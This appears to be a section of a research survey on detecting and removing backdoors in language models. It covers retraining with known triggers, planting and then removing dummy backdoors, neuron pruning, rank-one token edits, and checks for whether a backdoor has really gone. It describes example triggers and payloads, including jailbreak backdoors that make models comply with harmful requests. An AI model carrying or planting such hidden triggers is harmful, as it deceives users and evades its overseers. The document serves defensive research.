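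Retraining takes few examples when the exact trigger is known. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, inserted the trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary web texts and kept each text's original continuation. They trained for 20 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, which suppressed the targeted backdoor. If each sequence holds one text, this training included only about 200 triggered texts. Training on the same kind of web text without triggers left the backdoors working.

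### When removing one backdoor removes others

Bouger and colleagues tested whether this retraining also affects backdoors that it doesn't target. They used six models with one to eight billion weights, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Each model contained up to eight backdoors, and each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The payloads came in four pairs: switching to French or German, describing something positive or negative, writing only in capitals or only in lower case, and writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

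They removed one backdoor at a time and tested the rest. In the Llama model with eight billion weights, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor left it almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. Their average success rate was close to 100% after backdoors from the other pairs were removed.

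Removing one backdoor could also weaken others added at a different stage of training. Gaperon's developers had put its French and German triggers into the original pretraining data, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor, one of those six, weakened both language backdoors, and removing either language backdoor removed the other.

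One explanation is that the retrained models learned to ignore sequences of three strange words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results include evidence for and against it. The Bob and Alice triggers have the same form as the others but mostly survived, so ignoring the form can't be the whole explanation. Bouger and colleagues also ran a small test in which they replaced the positive backdoor's trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They did not try a trigger that is a topic or a tone, which would be a harder test.

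They explain the pattern with a measure of how similarly two removals change the model. For each attention head and feed-forward component c, they run prompts with one particular trigger and record s(c), the average distance between the component's activations before and after a removal. The distance between removals i and j is

D = Σ_c |s_i(c) − s_j(c)|

Here j is the removal that targets the trigger directly. When D is small, the other removal usually suppresses that trigger too. In the larger Llama model, the rank correlation between D and the remaining attack success is 0.93. This is partly to be expected whatever the mechanism, because once a trigger has stopped working, the model's activations on it will probably resemble those of a model in which someone removed it directly. D therefore describes successful transfer better than it explains it, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger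 can't compute it.

Removing the backdoors barely lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge. The model scored 70.0 with the backdoors and between 69.5 and 69.8 after each removal. Its score had fallen more, from 74.7 to 70.0, during the training that planted the backdoors. Bouger and colleagues attribute this earlier drop to the web text used in training. Their control can't confirm that, since it also started from the backdoored model. Training a model on the same text without any backdoors would settle the question.

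### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

If removing one backdoor can suppress another, an auditor who can't find the trigger could plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then remove that second backdoor. Two teams have tested this idea.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, plant two triggers of different types. In one case, the attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024" and its payload was to start the answer with "Aha". The defenders planted "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", both of which produced "What can I say". While planting them, they also pulled the two triggers' activations together in the last layer. Write h_i for the last-layer vector of prompt i, and μ_1 and μ_2 for the average vectors of the two planted triggers. The extra loss is

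L_cluster = Σ_k Σ_m mean over prompts i with trigger k of ‖h_i − μ_m‖²

where k and m each take the values 1 and 2. Every planted prompt therefore moves towards both averages. Lin and colleagues found that prompts with the attacker's trigger ended up in the same region and tended to produce the planted answer. Further fine-tuning then replaced that answer with normal ones on the planted triggers, and the attacker's trigger mostly stopped working too.

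Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, plant only one trigger and add no clustering loss. In their main tests, the attacker's backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. The attacker's triggers, which the defenders did not know, were a long random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. The defenders first trained the model to comply with 200 harmful requests containing "BadMagic" while refusing other harmful requests. They then trained it to refuse 200 requests containing "BadMagic".

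The table gives averages over three triggers per model. The first team measured ordinary ability by accuracy on a sentiment classification task, and the second by a score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations.

| Test | Model | Attack success before | After | Ordinary ability before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 96% | 6% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
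| Lin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 94% | 3% | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 4% | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 3% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 2% | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 73% | 0.3% | 4.6 | 4.1 |

These are large reductions, and only Mistral in the second test lost much of its ordinary ability. The second method took less than nine minutes on one GPU. Fine-tuning without a planted backdoor was much less effective. In the first team's tests, it left average attack success rates of 41% on Mistral and about 90% on the other two models. In the second team's tests on Llama, training on refusals alone left rates between 24% and 88%, depending on the trigger.

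That last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting, because the refusal training contained no "BadMagic". A stricter control would train the model to refuse requests with "BadMagic" without first planting it as a trigger. Iwahana and colleagues also tested a Bible-like style as the planted trigger, and the method also worked. But that style already got past the models' refusals on 72% to 86% of prompts before anything was planted. The removal step may only have trained the models to resist unusual phrasing, which could be useful but would not require a planted backdoor.

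Knowing the kind of payload seems essential. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that added "You are stupid" to answers, removing it lowered the jailbreak backdoor's attack success only from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and not at all on Mistral. They suggest planting several backdoors with different payloads, but did not test this.

Lin and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. Their planted and unknown payloads differed, but in the main tests both interrupted the same sentiment task, and the final fine-tuning taught the model to answer that task normally. This is an easier setting than a general chat model whose payload could be anything. They also report success rates from 0% to 8% on backdoors installed through preference training or direct weight editing.

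Backdoors with the same payload may share the mechanism that produces it, which could explain the pattern. Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changes the activations at the last token of a prompt. For two jailbreak triggers of the same type, these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Some pairs of different types reached 0.6 to 0.8. An ordinary jailbreak string produced a less similar change, even on 16 prompts where all the answers had nearly the same meaning. An attacker could try to build a backdoor that uses a different mechanism, and Iwahana and colleagues did not test their method against one.

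### Pruning neurons with a substitute trigger

In retraining, the optimiser determines which weights change. Pruning instead finds the neurons that respond to the trigger and weakens them. Li and colleagues prune this way, using the garbled strings from their gradient search in place of the attacker's trigger.

They compute each neuron's average activation on harmful prompts with a garbled string, A_trig, and its average on prompts without one, A_normal. When both are positive, they select the neuron if

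A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

For Llama 2, the two tests require a neuron's activation to rise by more than 1 (η) and by more than 25% (λ = 0.25). A neuron that goes from 4 to 5.5 passes both, since it rises by 1.5, or 38%. One that goes from 10 to 11.5 fails the second test because it rises by only 15%. In some parts of the network, the method also selects neurons whose activation changes sign and moves by more than η. It then multiplies the weights of the selected neurons by a small number, which nearly switches them off.

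This affected about 0.1% of the neurons. Across five models and four attacks, the average success rate of the attacker's original triggers fell from 65% to 2.5%, even though the auditor had chosen the neurons using only substitute triggers. The remaining success rate was highest on Llama 2, at 10%. The models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance across three tests of conversation and coding.

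This is the best evidence that an approximate trigger can be enough, but the test was easier than a real audit. It included a garbled string only if the string's success rate reached 90% of the original trigger's, which a real auditor couldn't calculate. It's also unclear which damping factor was used, because the paper gives 0.01 in its settings and 0.1 in a later comparison. The difference matters because very low values badly damaged ordinary performance.

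If the garbled strings are ordinary jailbreaks, weakening the neurons that respond to them could restore refusals in general without changing anything specific to the backdoor. That would still be a good result for an owner who only wants the model to refuse harmful requests. It would not help against a backdoor that makes the model quote Voldemort or adopt a political slant, because those behaviors don't depend on suppressing refusals.

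Simple fine-tuning was competitive on some models. Training on safe answers cut average attack success to between 1% and 3% on both Qwen models and on Gemma, but left it above 50% on both Llama models. An auditor who has a working trigger to test with could reasonably try fine-tuning first.

### Editing out a single token

Khilar tried a much smaller edit, which stops the early layers from reading one recovered token. In its usual form, such an edit takes a weight matrix W and a vector u of length 1 that points in the token's direction, and replaces the matrix with

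W′ = W − (Wu)uᵀ

Then W′u = 0, so the component of an input along u no longer affects the matrix's output, while inputs at right angles to u produce the same output as before. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change because it alters the matrix along a single direction.

On 17 small backdoored models, applying the edit to the first six layers cut average attack success from 100% to 14%, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 87% to 82%. The method chose a real trigger token in 15 of the models, where the figures imply an average attack success rate of about 2%. In the other two it chose "phase" and "capital" instead, and the figures are consistent with the backdoor still working every time. Because the models answered questions about capital cities, removing "capital" also appears to have cut that model's ordinary accuracy to about 3%.

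Removing the direction of a token can fail even when the token is part of the trigger. In tests on the trigger "Zenith protocol:", removing the direction of "Zen" left the backdoor intact and damaged ordinary answers, because that direction overlaps with those of common tokens.

The edit also did slightly worse than the simple filter, which deletes the token from the prompt. Across six models, the average attack success rate was 10% after the edit and 5% with the filter. Khilar therefore doesn't recommend the edit as a defence. Its one advantage is that the fix stays in the model when someone passes the model on.

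Restoring every weight that the method reads, which seems a more thorough repair, left attack success at 97%. This is probably because the original weights can still process the token and pass it on to later layers, which contain enough of the backdoor to respond. Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 and 15 layers of three models to remove the behaviour.

### Checking that the backdoor has gone

A low success rate on the prompts used for retraining is very weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. The auditor also needs to test triggered prompts that the model did not see during retraining, including other wordings, positions in the prompt and languages. For the Harry Potter model, these could be prompts in which the user is obsessed with Hogwarts or with the films. If the payload still appears on these prompts, the retraining has only narrowed the trigger.

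A test with few prompts can also miss a backdoor that still works occasionally. Iwahana and colleagues measured jailbreak success on 99 prompts, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. At that rate, an attacker who could try 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the auditor knows the payload, they can also compare how much probability the repaired model and a clean model assign to it after the trigger. A clear difference would reveal a weakened backdoor even if the payload never appears in the sampled answers.

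Retraining changes the suspect model's activations on many prompts, so the old reference model no longer matches it, and gaps between the two could appear on almost any prompt. To score the groups again, the auditor has to train the reference model again on the repaired model's activations and compare the new scores with a new null distribution.

If a high-scoring group looks normal after retraining, that is evidence that the backdoor is gone, but not proof. If the retraining set contained calm questions about Harry Potter, the model may have learned to treat those questions as ordinary while keeping a narrower trigger. A working backdoor can have near misses that barely stand out, as in the model that turns romantic towards distressed users. The auditor should therefore leave some related groups out of the retraining and check whether their scores also fall.

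A group of prompts that still stands out doesn't prove that the removal failed either. In one of Khilar's Qwen models, an attempt to disguise the backdoor had destroyed it, yet the weight-reading method still ranked the trigger first. Activation gaps could also remain after a backdoor is gone. Retraining on hundreds of prompts about one subject might even create a new gap for that subject, so it would be useful to compare the retrained model with a clean model retrained on the same prompts.

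The backdoor can also come back, as it did in the sleeper agents that had learned to talk like pirates. The success rates reported here for the removal methods come from tests soon after removal. To check for a later return, an auditor could fine-tune a copy of the repaired model on ordinary data and run the held-out triggers again. This would be especially worthwhile if the owner plans to keep updating the model.

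### From anomalous groups to a repaired model

None of these removal studies starts from anomalous prompt groups. Bouger and colleagues chose the triggers they removed, and the planted-backdoor methods avoid looking for the attacker's trigger. Khilar finds an unknown trigger and repairs the model, but only for fixed phrases and by reading the model's weights. Shen and colleagues also find and remove a backdoor, but they start with the payload and the poisoned training data. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the anomalous groups and outlined a search for the trigger, but did not run it.

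The model that turns romantic towards distressed users would be a good first test of the whole process. One of its top groups, in which users report the death of a parent, meets the trigger or comes close to it. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could write confirmers and decoys from that group, retrain on the prompts that produce the payload, and test the retrained model on other kinds of distress, such as illness. This would show whether removing the part of a semantic trigger that the auditor found also removes the parts they missed.

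The models with a secret suffix need a different approach, because their top groups point only to the payload. The method of Iwahana and colleagues may still work, since it requires knowing the kind of payload but not the trigger. The contest organisers have published the suffixes, so researchers could plant a jailbreak backdoor of their own in these models, remove it, and then test whether the original suffixes still work.
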